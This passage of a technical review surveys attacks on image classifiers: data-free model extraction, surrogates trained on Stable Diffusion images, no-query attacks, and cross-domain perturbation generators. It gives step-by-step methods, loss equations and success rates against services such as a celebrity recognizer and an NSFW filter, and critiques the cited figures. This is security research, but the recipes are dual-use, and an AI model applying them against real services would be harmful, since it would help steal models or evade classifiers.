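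The table shows the surrogate's average accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval, in each quarter of a budget of 10 million label-only queries.

| Share of queries used | CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10, MetaDFME | CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 41.90 ± 3.48 | 54.39 ± 5.50 | 12.94 ± 1.71 | 21.76 ± 3.27 |
| 25–50% | 61.20 ± 2.01 | 76.37 ± 0.46 | 27.39 ± 1.63 | 45.35 ± 0.63 |
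| 50–75% | 73.40 ± 0.80 | 81.52 ± 0.25 | 38.21 ± 0.63 | 53.46 ± 0.29 |
| 75–100% | 80.94 ± 0.73 | 82.95 ± 0.35 | 46.47 ± 0.78 | 55.54 ± 0.18 |

MetaDFME's accuracy was less stable than DisGUIDE's in the first quarter of the attack but more stable afterwards. It also rose much faster, so MetaDFME would most benefit an attacker who had to stop halfway. By the end, MetaDFME led by 3.42 points on CIFAR-10 (85.24% against 81.82%), 6.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 10.3 points on MNIST. It had almost no lead on SVHN, where both surrogates nearly matched the target.

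The intervals understate how much either method's results could vary for an attacker, because they describe the uncertainty of an average over many checkpoints and the attacker ends up with just one. The batch size and testing schedule imply about 49 checkpoints per quarter. If the intervals follow the usual formula, a single checkpoint in the last quarter on CIFAR-10 would typically be about 2.6 points from the average for DisGUIDE and 1.2 points for MetaDFME.

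The comparison also depends on how the target scales its input. Nguyen and colleagues report that the original DisGUIDE experiments gave the target images with the same pixel range as the generator's output, which a real attacker could not count on. They removed this match for both methods, which may be why DisGUIDE scored 81.82% here but 87.93% with fewer queries in its own paper. MetaDFME's 85.24% is therefore the better result under stricter conditions, but not the highest label-only accuracy on CIFAR-10.

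MetaDFME's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on the number of adaptation steps. It was 81.00% with one step instead of two, slightly below DisGUIDE's, and 83.22% with five. Nguyen and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether a steadier surrogate also produces adversarial examples that transfer more reliably.

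## Can ready-made image generators supply the data?

Training a generator against the target uses up queries before the generator produces useful images. An attacker can skip this stage by using a public text-to-image model, which can already draw most everyday objects. The attacker can prompt it with the target's class names, collect any number of pictures without querying the target, and save the queries for labelling them.

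Most of these public generators are diffusion models, which *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes as "nothing more than image denoisers". Developers add random noise to real images and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until the image is clean. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which steers every step towards an image that matches the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of the attacks below, works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent code, and decodes it into a full image at the end.

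### Pre-training on class names

The simplest attack of this kind comes from *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025). It has four steps:

1. Prompt Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and collect 200,000 images.
2. Shrink the images from 512 by 512 pixels to the target's input size.
3. Pre-train the surrogate on them, using the class name in each prompt as the label.
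4. Send a selection of the images, balanced across the classes, to the target once. Record its top labels and train the surrogate further on those.

Only the fourth step needs queries. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on real test images.

| Target's dataset | Target | Surrogate, no queries | Surrogate, label-only queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 80.6% | 81.5% (5,000); 87.86% (200,000) |
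| CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 45.5% | 60.5% (150,000) |

On CIFAR-10, the first 5,000 queries raise accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, so nearly all of the surrogate's accuracy at that point comes from the generated images and their prompts. When Shi and colleagues skipped pre-training on these images, accuracy with 5,000 queries fell from 81.8% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, a surrogate without pre-training reached 43.4% after 150,000 queries, slightly less than the pre-trained surrogate reached before any queries.

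At these budgets, the older methods have barely begun to train their generators. DisGUIDE, for example, reached only 12.57% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries.

### Transfer, and the source of the 98.68% figure

The paper's abstract gives a 98.68% success rate for adversarial attacks. The next table shows where that figure comes from. All the table's results are for CIFAR-10, with 150,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

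| Attack | Untargeted, labels only | Untargeted, probabilities | Targeted, labels only | Targeted, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.54% | 63.95% | 15.78% | 17.27% |
| BIM | 70.79% | 98.68% | 70.72% | 88.71% |
| PGD | 66.78% | 98.63% | 66.87% | 85.85% |

The 98.68% figure is for untargeted BIM when the target returns probabilities. The method in the main text uses only labels, and its matching figure is 70.79%. The best earlier method scored 55.43% in the same comparison, although its developers had reported far higher rates.

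Some of these numbers are hard to explain. With labels only, targeted BIM and PGD succeed as often as the untargeted versions, even though untargeted attacks should be much easier. The paper's six CIFAR-100 results with probabilities are each exactly 1.00 point above the CIFAR-10 results in the table. Separate experiments would almost never produce that pattern, so the CIFAR-100 figures are best ignored until someone repeats the experiment.

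In a further analysis in the appendix, the success rate of untargeted BIM on CIFAR-10 rises from 68.79% with 10,000 queries to 99.32% with 200,000. The analysis doesn't specify whether the target returned labels or probabilities. The surrogate's accuracy of 87.8% at 200,000 queries matches the label-only experiment, but the success rate is similar to that of the experiment with probabilities. If the target returned only labels, the success rate would have jumped by 28 points between 150,000 and 200,000 queries.

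Shi and colleagues also measured how well attacks transferred during pre-training, before any queries. Accuracy kept rising, but the attack success rate climbed quickly in the first five epochs (passes through the data) and then gradually fell. They recommend stopping early if transfer is the goal. However, an attacker could find the peak only by testing adversarial examples on the target.

### Steering the generator towards the target's data

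Prompting an image generator with class names alone can produce unsuitable pictures. In *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023) found that CIFAR-100 class names produced a mixture of drawings, landscapes, close-ups and text. For some classes, the target classified fewer than 10% of the pictures as the intended class. This may be why queries helped Shi and colleagues' surrogate more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

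Shao and colleagues' solution borrows from membership inference, an attack on privacy that tries to determine whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. It relies on the fact that training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training pictures. The model's answers for those pictures therefore change less when someone adds a little noise. The method has five steps:

1. Generate pictures from the class names.
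2. Add faint noise to each picture and query the target with both versions. Keep the picture if the answer hardly changes (or, with labels only, if the label stays the same).
3. Convert the kept pictures into latent codes and store ten per class.
4. Shift, rotate, crop or blur the stored codes, or blend two from the same class. Stable Diffusion turns each altered code into a new picture, with the class name as a second guide.
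5. Query the target with the new pictures and train the surrogate on its answers.

The pictures in the second step are new ones from Stable Diffusion, so the target can't have trained on them. The test selects pictures that the target classifies stably, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that the pictures resemble its training data.

The fourth step, latent-code augmentation, alters the picture's latent code. Ordinary data augmentation alters the picture itself, and rotating or shifting a picture leaves blank areas. If the attacker guides Stable Diffusion with such a picture, the blank areas reappear in its output. Stable Diffusion fills in the gaps when they are in the latent code instead.

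Shao and colleagues used 500,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 1 million for CIFAR-100. The table gives success rates for BIM.

| Target | Untargeted, probabilities | Untargeted, labels only | Targeted, probabilities | Targeted, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.33% | 90.65% | 74.79% | 70.09% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 97.59% | 97.98% | 50.46% | 47.46% |

Hiding the probabilities made this method only slightly less effective. However, its high untargeted success rates on CIFAR-100 depend on large perturbations, with an average Euclidean size of 4.06, compared with 0.94 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these correspond to typical changes of about 19/255 and 4/255 per value. A budget of 8/255 per value would allow a Euclidean size of at most 1.74, so the CIFAR-100 rates don't measure how well the attack would work under that limit.

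Shi and colleagues (2025) criticise this method for needing many queries for membership inference, but Shao and colleagues report that this stage, with probabilities, took 389 queries on CIFAR-10 and 5,100 on CIFAR-100, about 0.1% and 0.5% of the query budgets. The last step, labelling new pictures, uses nearly all the queries. On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks already succeeded about 90% of the time after roughly 200,000 queries.

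In an ablation on CIFAR-100, untargeted, label-only attacks had a success rate of 61.88% when the surrogate was trained on pictures made from class names alone. Training on the pictures that passed the noise test raised the rate to 66.34%, and adding latent-code augmentation raised it to 97.98%. The ablation did not test augmentation on unfiltered pictures, so the noise test may contribute more than the 4 points it added on its own, because it supplies the codes that the attacker then varies.

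With larger query budgets, the method even beat surrogates trained on the target's own training images. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the number of images, since the generator keeps producing new ones while each CIFAR dataset has only 50,000 for training.

### How long the head start lasts

Thesia and Suthar also ran DiMEx, their search through Stable Diffusion's latent codes, with larger query budgets. The table shows the surrogate's label-only agreement with the target for DiMEx and for DFME, which trains its generator from scratch.

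| Target's dataset | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | DFME, 2,000 queries | DiMEx, 100,000 queries | DFME, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 35.6% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 25.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.4% | 38.2% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 12.4% | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 59.4% | 40.0% |

DiMEx, which uses a ready-made generator, starts well ahead of DFME on all five datasets, but DFME overtakes it on three by 100,000 queries. DiMEx keeps a large lead only on CIFAR-100, which has the most classes. These DFME scores are much better than other papers report for label-only access, so it is uncertain how many queries DFME needs to overtake DiMEx.

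DFME's late lead might also shrink against a real service. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stealix* that DFME's images have fractional pixel values, while web services expect whole numbers from 0 to 255. In their CIFAR-10 test where the target returned probabilities, rounding cut the surrogate's accuracy from 87.4% to 76.4%. Stable Diffusion's pictures lose little from rounding because an attack that uses them doesn't depend on tiny differences between queries.

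Thesia and Suthar did not generate adversarial examples with their surrogates, so the evidence on how well attacks transfer from surrogates trained on diffusion-generated images still comes mainly from the 2023 and 2025 papers.

### Are these attacks data-free?

Shao and colleagues call their attack data-free because nobody trained or fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the target's training data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also lists their method under data-free attacks. The label fits the usual definition, since the surrogate trains on no real images.

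Stable Diffusion, though, learned from real images in a subset of LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. CIFAR-10's classes include cats, ships and trucks, which people often photograph and caption. Some of those photographs may reach the surrogate nearly unchanged, since Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training pictures from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.0. Generated images are therefore not entirely separate from real ones, though this doesn't mean that the generator holds the target's own training set.

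The attacker also needs to know the class names, which a service reveals if it returns labels like "truck" but not if it returns only "class 9". DaST, by contrast, needs only the number of classes.

Thesia and Suthar define a data-free attacker as one with neither the target's training data nor any substitute images from the same distribution. A ready-made generator that can produce thousands of cat images on request comes close to supplying such substitutes. It gives the attacker something like a very large collection of captioned public photos, which overlaps with the target's data for everyday objects. Zhuang and colleagues avoid this problem of definition by treating public images, generators trained from scratch and ready-made generators as three separate sources of queries.

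### Targets that web pictures cover poorly

The distinction matters most for specialised targets. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a classifier for EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset whose ten classes include "Forest", "Highway" and "River". Given only these names, Stable Diffusion tends to generate generic scenes rather than views from above. The table compares surrogates trained with 5,000 label-only queries.

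| Images sent to the target | EuroSAT | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own training images | 95.6% | 76.7% |
| Images from the other dataset in this table | 40.1% | 24.4% |
| Generated from class names | 51.2% | 27.4% |
| Generated by Stealix | 65.9% | 49.6% |

On EuroSAT, images generated from class names were only 11 points better than CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, and 44 points worse than real satellite images. A second method based on class names scored 39.2%, no better than the CIFAR-10 pictures.

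Better-worded prompts helped only slightly. To imitate a human attacker, Zhuang and colleagues had a vision-language model write prompts from the class name and a real example. The prompts mentioned aerial and satellite views, but accuracy rose only to 55.2%. The target classified just 8.8% of the pictures generated for the "Residential" class as "Residential".

Stealix replaces the class names with one real picture per class. It uses a model that compares text with images to adjust a prompt until the prompt matches that picture. It then generates ten pictures from the prompt and measures the share that the target assigns to the right class. It keeps the best prompts for the next round and uses pictures that the target labelled differently as examples of what to avoid. The final prompts are mostly gibberish to a human reader, but on EuroSAT the target assigned 73.7% of the resulting pictures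 to the intended class, compared with 41.0% for the vision-language model's prompts. The attack needs a few real images, so it isn't strictly data-free.

The CIFAR-10 column seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who reached 81.5% with class names and the same number of label-only queries. Much of the difference comes from their pre-training on 200,000 pictures labelled by prompt, since their surrogate scored 47.9% without it. Differences in training probably explain the remaining 20 points.

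Sometimes the generator can't produce images of a class. Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a public classifier that separates "safe" from "not safe for work" pictures, which its developer had trained on private data. Prompting with class names failed to produce unsafe pictures, and the surrogate's accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing. Stealix reached 73.0%, against 92.0% for the target. Zhuang and colleagues also report difficulties on two medical datasets, where Stable Diffusion has limited knowledge of the subject. All of these specialised tests measure accuracy, so it is unknown how well adversarial examples from such surrogates would transfer.

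## Can a surrogate be trained without querying the target?

In the no-box setting, an attacker without the training data also cannot query the target, either because the target runs inside a closed system or because its owner would notice the queries.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) introduced the first practical attack that neither queries the target nor uses its training data. The attacker trains a surrogate on no more than 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image to be altered. Attacking 5,000 ImageNet images required 250 such surrogates.

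### Why an ordinary classifier fails on 20 images

A network with millions of weights can memorise 20 images, telling them apart by accidental details such as a patch of sky. Once it labels them all correctly, the loss provides little signal for learning what separates the classes. Li and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on 20 images from two classes, using data augmentation and other standard remedies for overfitting. On new images from the same classes, the VGG classifier was right 68.49% of the time and the ResNet classifier 63.65%, where guessing would give 50%.

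Adversarial examples computed on such a classifier mostly disturb details that the target doesn't rely on. With a budget of 0.1 (25.5/255), they lowered the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers only from 87.55% to 81.29%.

The shortage of images may be only part of the problem, because a network also learns little from a two-class task. Jalwana and colleagues trained two-class surrogates on far more images, and these reached 76% to 99% accuracy on held-out images. Yet attacks computed on a single surrogate lowered the accuracy of ImageNet models by only 20.51 percentage points. Attacks computed on three surrogates together lowered it by 33.63 points with two classes and 40.33 points with 14.

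### Learning to restore images

Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, a network with an encoder that turns an image into a set of features and a decoder that turns the features back into an image. An auto-encoder is trained to reproduce every pixel, so each image provides more training signal than a single label would.

A plain auto-encoder minimises ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x‖², the squared difference between its output and its input. It can do this well without learning any features that distinguish one class from another. Li and colleagues therefore damaged each image first and trained the network to restore it:

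L = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ‖²

The transformation T either rotates the image by a multiple of 90 degrees or cuts it into four tiles and shuffles them. To turn a picture of a dog upright, the network must learn something about how dogs look. This is self-supervised learning, since the task comes from the images and needs no labels.

The most effective version does use the labels. The attacker picks one image from each class as its prototype, x⁽⁰⁾ or x⁽¹⁾, and trains the network to turn every image of a class into that class's prototype:

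L = (1/n) · Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ) · ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽⁰⁾‖² + yᵢ · ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽¹⁾‖²]

The label yᵢ is 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms counts for each image. If the classes are koalas and tanks, the model must turn every koala picture into the same chosen koala and every tank picture into the same chosen tank. To do this, the encoder has to tell koalas from tanks. Li and colleagues also trained a version with 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes. They used it as a classifier by checking which prototypes its outputs were closer to, and it classified 73.12% of new images correctly.

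### Attacking a network that outputs images

An auto-encoder has no class probabilities, so the attacker needs a substitute for the usual cross-entropy loss. Li and colleagues calculated a probability from distances. Let o be the network's output for the image under attack, x̃₊ the image it should produce, and x̃ⱼ each of the candidates, which are x̃₊ and images from the other class. Then

p = exp(−‖o − x̃₊‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖o − x̃ⱼ‖²)

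and the attack increases −log p. Suppose that the squared distance is 1 to the right prototype and 3 to the wrong one. Then p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the attack changes the distances to 2.5 and 2, p falls to 0.38 and the loss rises to 0.97.

The attacker runs BIM on this loss for 200 steps and then refines the result with 100 steps of the intermediate-level attack (ILA), a method from *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). If h(x) is the encoder's output for the original image and x₁ is the image that BIM produced, ILA looks for an image x′ within the budget that maximises

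(h(x′) − h(x)) · (h(x₁) − h(x))

In other words, BIM finds a direction in which to change the features, and ILA pushes them as far as possible in that direction.

The special loss seems to make little difference. When Li and colleagues skipped BIM and used an image of the other class to guide ILA, the targets' average accuracy was 32.47%, compared with 31.26% for the full procedure.

### An unequal comparison with full training data

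The table shows the average accuracy of the eight ImageNet classifiers under attack. Lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Surrogate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.55% | 87.55% |
| Classifier, 20 images | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Plain auto-encoder, 20 images | 57.78% | 65.13% |
| Jigsaw, 20 images | 46.04% | 54.41% |
| Rotation, 20 images | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Prototypes, 1 decoder, 20 images | 33.94% | 45.73% |
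| Prototypes, 20 decoders, 20 images | 31.26% | 43.11% |
| ResNet-50, all 1.2 million ImageNet training images | 36.26% | 39.24% |

At the larger budget, a surrogate trained on 20 images appears to beat one trained on the targets' entire training set, but the attacks differed. Li and colleagues used BIM followed by ILA on the auto-encoders, but describe only 300 steps of BIM for the ResNet-50.

ILA greatly increases the success rate of adversarial examples computed on a ResNet-50. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), by the same three researchers, Li, Guo and Chen, attacked ten ImageNet models, including the same eight architectures, and counted only images that the models had classified correctly. At ε = 0.1, examples computed on a ResNet-50 succeeded 55.34% of the time with BIM alone and 94.89% with ILA added. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*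 (2022) reports a similar increase at ε = 16/255, from 48.35% to 87.45%.

With the same refinement, the ResNet-50 would therefore probably have cut the targets' accuracy to around 5%. On the stricter count, the 20-decoder surrogate succeeds about 64% of the time, while a ResNet-50 with ILA succeeds 79.68% of the time with half the perturbation budget (ε = 0.05). Twenty images are enough for a strong attack, but not one as strong as the training data allows.

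Li and colleagues also tried TAP, another attack on intermediate layers. It left the targets with 77.39% accuracy when they used the small classifier and 28.82% when they used prototypes, so a missing refinement does not explain the small classifier's failure.

The perturbation budgets are also large. The NeurIPS (2020) reviewers of the no-box paper thought people could probably see changes of this size, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that moiré-like patterns can appear at ε = 0.1. At a budget of 0.08, the 20-decoder surrogate did about 12 points worse than at 0.1, while the ResNet-50 did only 3 points worse. One reviewer also criticised the lack of error bars.

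The attack also worked on Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service. Li and colleagues trained each surrogate on ten face pictures of two people and reduced the service's accuracy from 100% to 15.40% at ε = 0.1 and to 33.67% at ε = 0.08. A surrogate trained on millions of images reduced it to 14.29% and 21.85% at the same values of ε.

### Making the restoration task harder

An auto-encoder can still memorise 20 images, even if they arrive rotated or shuffled. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, made this harder by attacking the surrogate while training it. Each iteration has three steps for an image x and a surrogate F:

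1. Change x in one gradient step, by at most 2/255 per pixel value, to increase the restoration error ‖F(T(x′)) − x‖². Call the result x′.
2. Rotate or shuffle both x and x′, and run both through the surrogate.
3. Update the surrogate's weights to reduce

‖F(T(x′)) − x‖² + ‖F(T(x)) − x‖² + ‖Fₑ(T(x′)) − Fₑ(T(x))‖²

where Fₑ is the encoder's output. The first two terms train the surrogate to recover the clean image from both versions, and the third trains the encoder to give both versions similar features. This is a min-max objective, since the first step maximises an error that the third step minimises. The perturbation depends on the current weights, so the surrogate can't simply memorise a fixed set of inputs.

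With 20 images per surrogate and ε = 0.1, this lowered the average accuracy of seven convolutional networks from 43.27% to 26.87% for rotation and from 43.71% to 24.81% for jigsaw. Part of these drops may come from a change in the attack, which here only maximises the restoration error. For prototypes, Malik and colleagues kept Li and colleagues' attack, and accuracy fell less, from 29.29% to 22.84%. Vision transformers were more robust, with 36.94% accuracy under the prototype attack.

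Making the surrogate too robust weakens the attack. When Malik and colleagues raised the training perturbation from 2/255 to 8/255, the targets' accuracy under the rotation attack rose to 34.01%. They explain that a very smooth loss is hard for the attacker to increase. *Defense That Attacks: How Robust Models Become Better Attackers* (2025) also studies robust models as surrogates in attacks without queries.

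The rotation and jigsaw tasks need no labels, so the attacker can also use large image collections from other sources. Malik and colleagues trained single auto-encoders on 40,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, 79,000 paintings or 50,000 comics images. The table gives the seven networks' average accuracy at ε = 0.08, with and without the adversarial training.

| Surrogate's training images | Rotation, without | Rotation, with | Jigsaw, without | Jigsaw, with |
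|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ImageNet images per surrogate | 51.39% | 40.37% | 52.13% | 39.14% |
| COCO | 38.47% | 35.72% | 51.75% | 43.60% |
| Paintings | 36.81% | 30.48% | 51.56% | 44.42% |
| Comics | 62.46% | 39.16% | 69.89% | 52.65% |

A large collection of paintings was more useful than 20 images of the right kind with rotation, but less useful with jigsaw and adversarial training. Adversarial training helped most on comics, where the ordinary surrogates were weakest. With a single auto-encoder, the attacker also doesn't have to train a new one for every 20 images.

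Because the attack doesn't involve classes, it also works on targets that aren't classifiers. Perturbations with ε up to 0.1 from the rotation surrogate trained on paintings lowered the score of the object detector DETR from 39.7 to 11.9.

### Using only the first layer

A classifier trained on few images may still have useful first layers, because these respond to simple features such as edges and textures, which a network can learn from little data. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a reduced ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet images, about one per class, with heavy data augmentation. It classified 96.38% of its training images correctly but only 2.36% of new ones. They computed adversarial examples using only its first layer.

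The attacker chooses a guide image g from another class and alters x until the first layer's output φ(x′) resembles φ(g). The target's first layer will have somewhat different weights, however. If the surrogate's weights are w and the target's are w + wA, then

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax)

An error in the weights therefore has the same effect as a change in the input. Sun and colleagues used this to make the attack more reliable. They look for the x′ that solves

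min over x′ of max over Δ, Δ_g of d(φ(g + Δ_g), φ(x′ + Δ))

where d is a measure of distance, and Δ and Δ_g are small changes that make the two outputs as different as possible. The adversarial example then has to work for a range of possible first layers.

The next table shows the average accuracy of seven ImageNet models under PGD.

| Where the attack is computed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
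| No attack | 66.99% | 66.99% |
| Whole surrogate, 1,000 images | 50.31% | 58.80% |
| First layer, 1,000 images | 26.69% | 47.58% |
| First layer with worst-case changes, 1,000 images | 17.37% | 42.61% |
| Whole ResNet-18, all ImageNet training images | 14.25% | 23.69% |

Ignoring the later layers accounts for most of the improvement at ε = 0.1. Sun and colleagues emphasise that, at this budget, their attack came within about 3 points of one that used the full training data. The gap was 19 points at ε = 0.05, and 8 points at ε = 0.1 when both attacks used a stronger method that applies random transformations to the image at each step.

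They also report a large lead over Li and colleagues' prototypes, with target accuracy falling to 17.37% rather than 29.29%. But the 29.29% comes from the earlier paper, whose targets used the same seven architectures but started at about 87% accuracy, compared with 66.99% for the newer targets. The targets kept 26% of their starting accuracy under the new attack and 34% under the old one, so the real lead is smaller.

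Labels were almost unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained another surrogate on 1,000 unlabelled images with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. The targets' accuracy under attack was 18.08%, less than 1 percentage point higher than with labels.

A ready-made ResNet-50 trained on "out-of-distribution" images from STL-10 did even better, at 15.96%, and the attacker needed only two ImageNet pictures. This is weak evidence about how well unrelated data works, since STL-10's creators took its photographs from ImageNet. The ResNet-50 was also larger than the other surrogates and trained on many more images.

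### Attacking without a surrogate

At large budgets, an attacker may not need to train anything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, replace an image's fine detail with that of a drawn pattern. They use ordinary plotting software to draw concentric circles, and repeat the drawing in a 6-by-6 grid. If q is this pattern and G is a blur, the adversarial example is

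x′ = clip(x ∗ G + q − q ∗ G)

where ∗ means applying the blur. The term x ∗ G keeps the image's smooth areas, and q − q ∗ G adds the pattern's sharp edges. The clip operation keeps every pixel value within the budget, so some of the image's own detail survives.

On ImageNet images that all ten targets had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 98.13% of the time with a perturbation limit of 25.5/255 and 88.67% of the time with a limit of 16/255. The best transfer attack in the same comparison used a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and succeeded 88.84% of the time at 16/255.

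Zhang and colleagues list Li and colleagues' best result as 68.74%, which counts pictures that the targets already misclassified. Excluding those, it is about 64%, so the drawn pattern's lead is even larger.

This makes the results at ε = 0.1 harder to interpret. If repeated circles can fool nearly every model at that budget, a high success rate is poor evidence that a surrogate has learned anything specific to the target's task. Differences between surrogates under the same attack are more informative, as are results at smaller budgets. At 10/255, the circles caused an average error rate of only 38.85% on classifiers of bird species, cars and aircraft, although these were not the same targets as at ε = 0.1.

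### No-query attacks with more data

Attackers who can't query the target may still be able to collect many more than 20 images. Jalwana and colleagues trained surrogates on scraped pictures, and their best group, four networks with 14 classes each, lowered ImageNet models' accuracy by 61.02 percentage points. For two-class surrogates, using queries to label 10,000 images per class near the target's decision boundary improved the attack by only 5.1%.

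*Q-FAKER* (2025) applies a similarly strict setting to text classifiers. The attacker trains the surrogate on a different dataset from the target's, sees none of the target's outputs, and gets one attempt per sentence. For images, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) starts from large encoders pretrained by self-supervised learning, so the attacker doesn't have to train a surrogate on a few images.

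## Do public models trained on other data work as surrogates?

An attacker who can't query the target can download a public model and compute adversarial examples on it instead of training a small surrogate on a few images. The public model may have been trained on ImageNet or on a huge number of captioned web images, but the target may handle different images, have different classes or serve a different purpose.

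A transfer attack uses two sets of images, one to train the surrogate and one to compute the perturbations. Some experiments described as "cross-domain" change only the second set.

### Why the usual loss fails

Cross-entropy uses the surrogate's probability for the true class, but the surrogate may not have that class. For example, the target might classify 100 kinds of aircraft, while an ImageNet surrogate has a class for airliners but none for the Boeing 747. The attacker could use the surrogate's prediction, "airliner", as the label and lower its probability. That might change the prediction to "warplane" without disturbing the details that the target uses to distinguish airliners. If the target classifies house numbers, the surrogate's prediction may be unrelated to the image.

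The layers before the last one respond to more general features, which are useful for many tasks. An attacker can change the output of one of these layers as much as the perturbation budget allows. This needs no labels and doesn't depend on the surrogate's classes.

### Perturbation generators and the 99% figure

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, kept a class-based loss but changed its form. They trained a generator that takes a real image and returns an altered copy, unlike the generators in data-free attacks, which start from noise. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, and each round has four steps:

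1. Feed an image x to the generator.
2. Clip the result to within ε of x at every pixel value. Call it x′.
3. Run both x and x′ through the surrogate, which gives raw class scores a and a′.
4. Update the generator to increase the loss.

After training, the attacker passes each image through the generator once, with no further optimisation.

The loss is the relativistic cross-entropy,

L = −log [exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ)]

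where y is the image's class. It measures how far the perturbation has lowered the score for y compared with the other scores. Suppose the clean scores are (5, 1, 0), the first class is correct and the generator has not yet changed anything. Ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of only −0.02 with respect to the first score, because the surrogate is already 98% confident. In the relativistic version every difference is 0, so the gradient is 1/3 − 1 = −0.67, which gives the generator a much stronger signal. With a ResNet-152 surrogate and paintings as training images, the new loss raised the success rate against DenseNet-121 from 66.45% to 75.21%.

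The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. The surrogates behind the rates near 99% were ImageNet classifiers, like the targets. At a budget of 10/255, a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 98.97% of the time and ResNet-152 47.90% of the time. Training on ImageNet pictures instead raised these rates to 99.44% and 52.64%. Across all the surrogates in this comparison, using paintings instead of ImageNet pictures lowered the success rate by between less than 1 point and 12 points. The generator's training images therefore mattered fairly little when the surrogate and the target were trained on the same data.

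In a stricter experiment, the surrogate was ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The next table shows how often the perturbations changed an ImageNet model's prediction, again at 10/255.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| ChexNet, generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
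| ChexNet, generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| ChexNet, generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

When both the surrogate and the images came from medicine, the attack beat random noise by only about 4 percentage points on two of the three targets. It did worst against DenseNet-121, even though the surrogate, ChexNet, has the same architecture. Naseer and colleagues also report rates of about 88% and 72% for ChexNet, but at a budget of 32/255, where random noise alone changed 40% to 61% of the answers.

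The generator's training images mattered more here, since comics and paintings worked better than X-rays on every target. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), a follow-up that makes models predict a chosen wrong class, also reports that its generator can learn from paintings. That method still uses 1,300 ImageNet pictures of each target class.

### Attacking features instead of classes

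Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, reversed the direction. Their attack, BIA, starts from ImageNet, for which an attacker can easily find both images and models, and aims at targets trained on something else. The generator has the same architecture as Naseer and colleagues', but its loss uses the features f_L from a middle layer L of the surrogate:

minimise cos(f_L(x′), f_L(x))

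Minimising this cosine similarity pushes the altered image's features in a different direction from the original's.

The targets included coarse-grained classifiers, which separate broad categories, and fine-grained ones, which separate similar things such as bird species. All the attacks in the table used a DenseNet-169 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255. The figures show the targets' accuracy under attack, so lower is better for the attacker. Each ImageNet figure is an average over six models, and each fine-grained figure is an average over three.

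| Target's dataset | No attack | PGD | Generator, class loss | Generator, feature loss (BIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 39.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| Bird species | 86.9% | 80.1% | 57.0% | 30.1% |
| Cars | 93.6% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| Aircraft | 92.1% | 82.9% | 61.2% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.6% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
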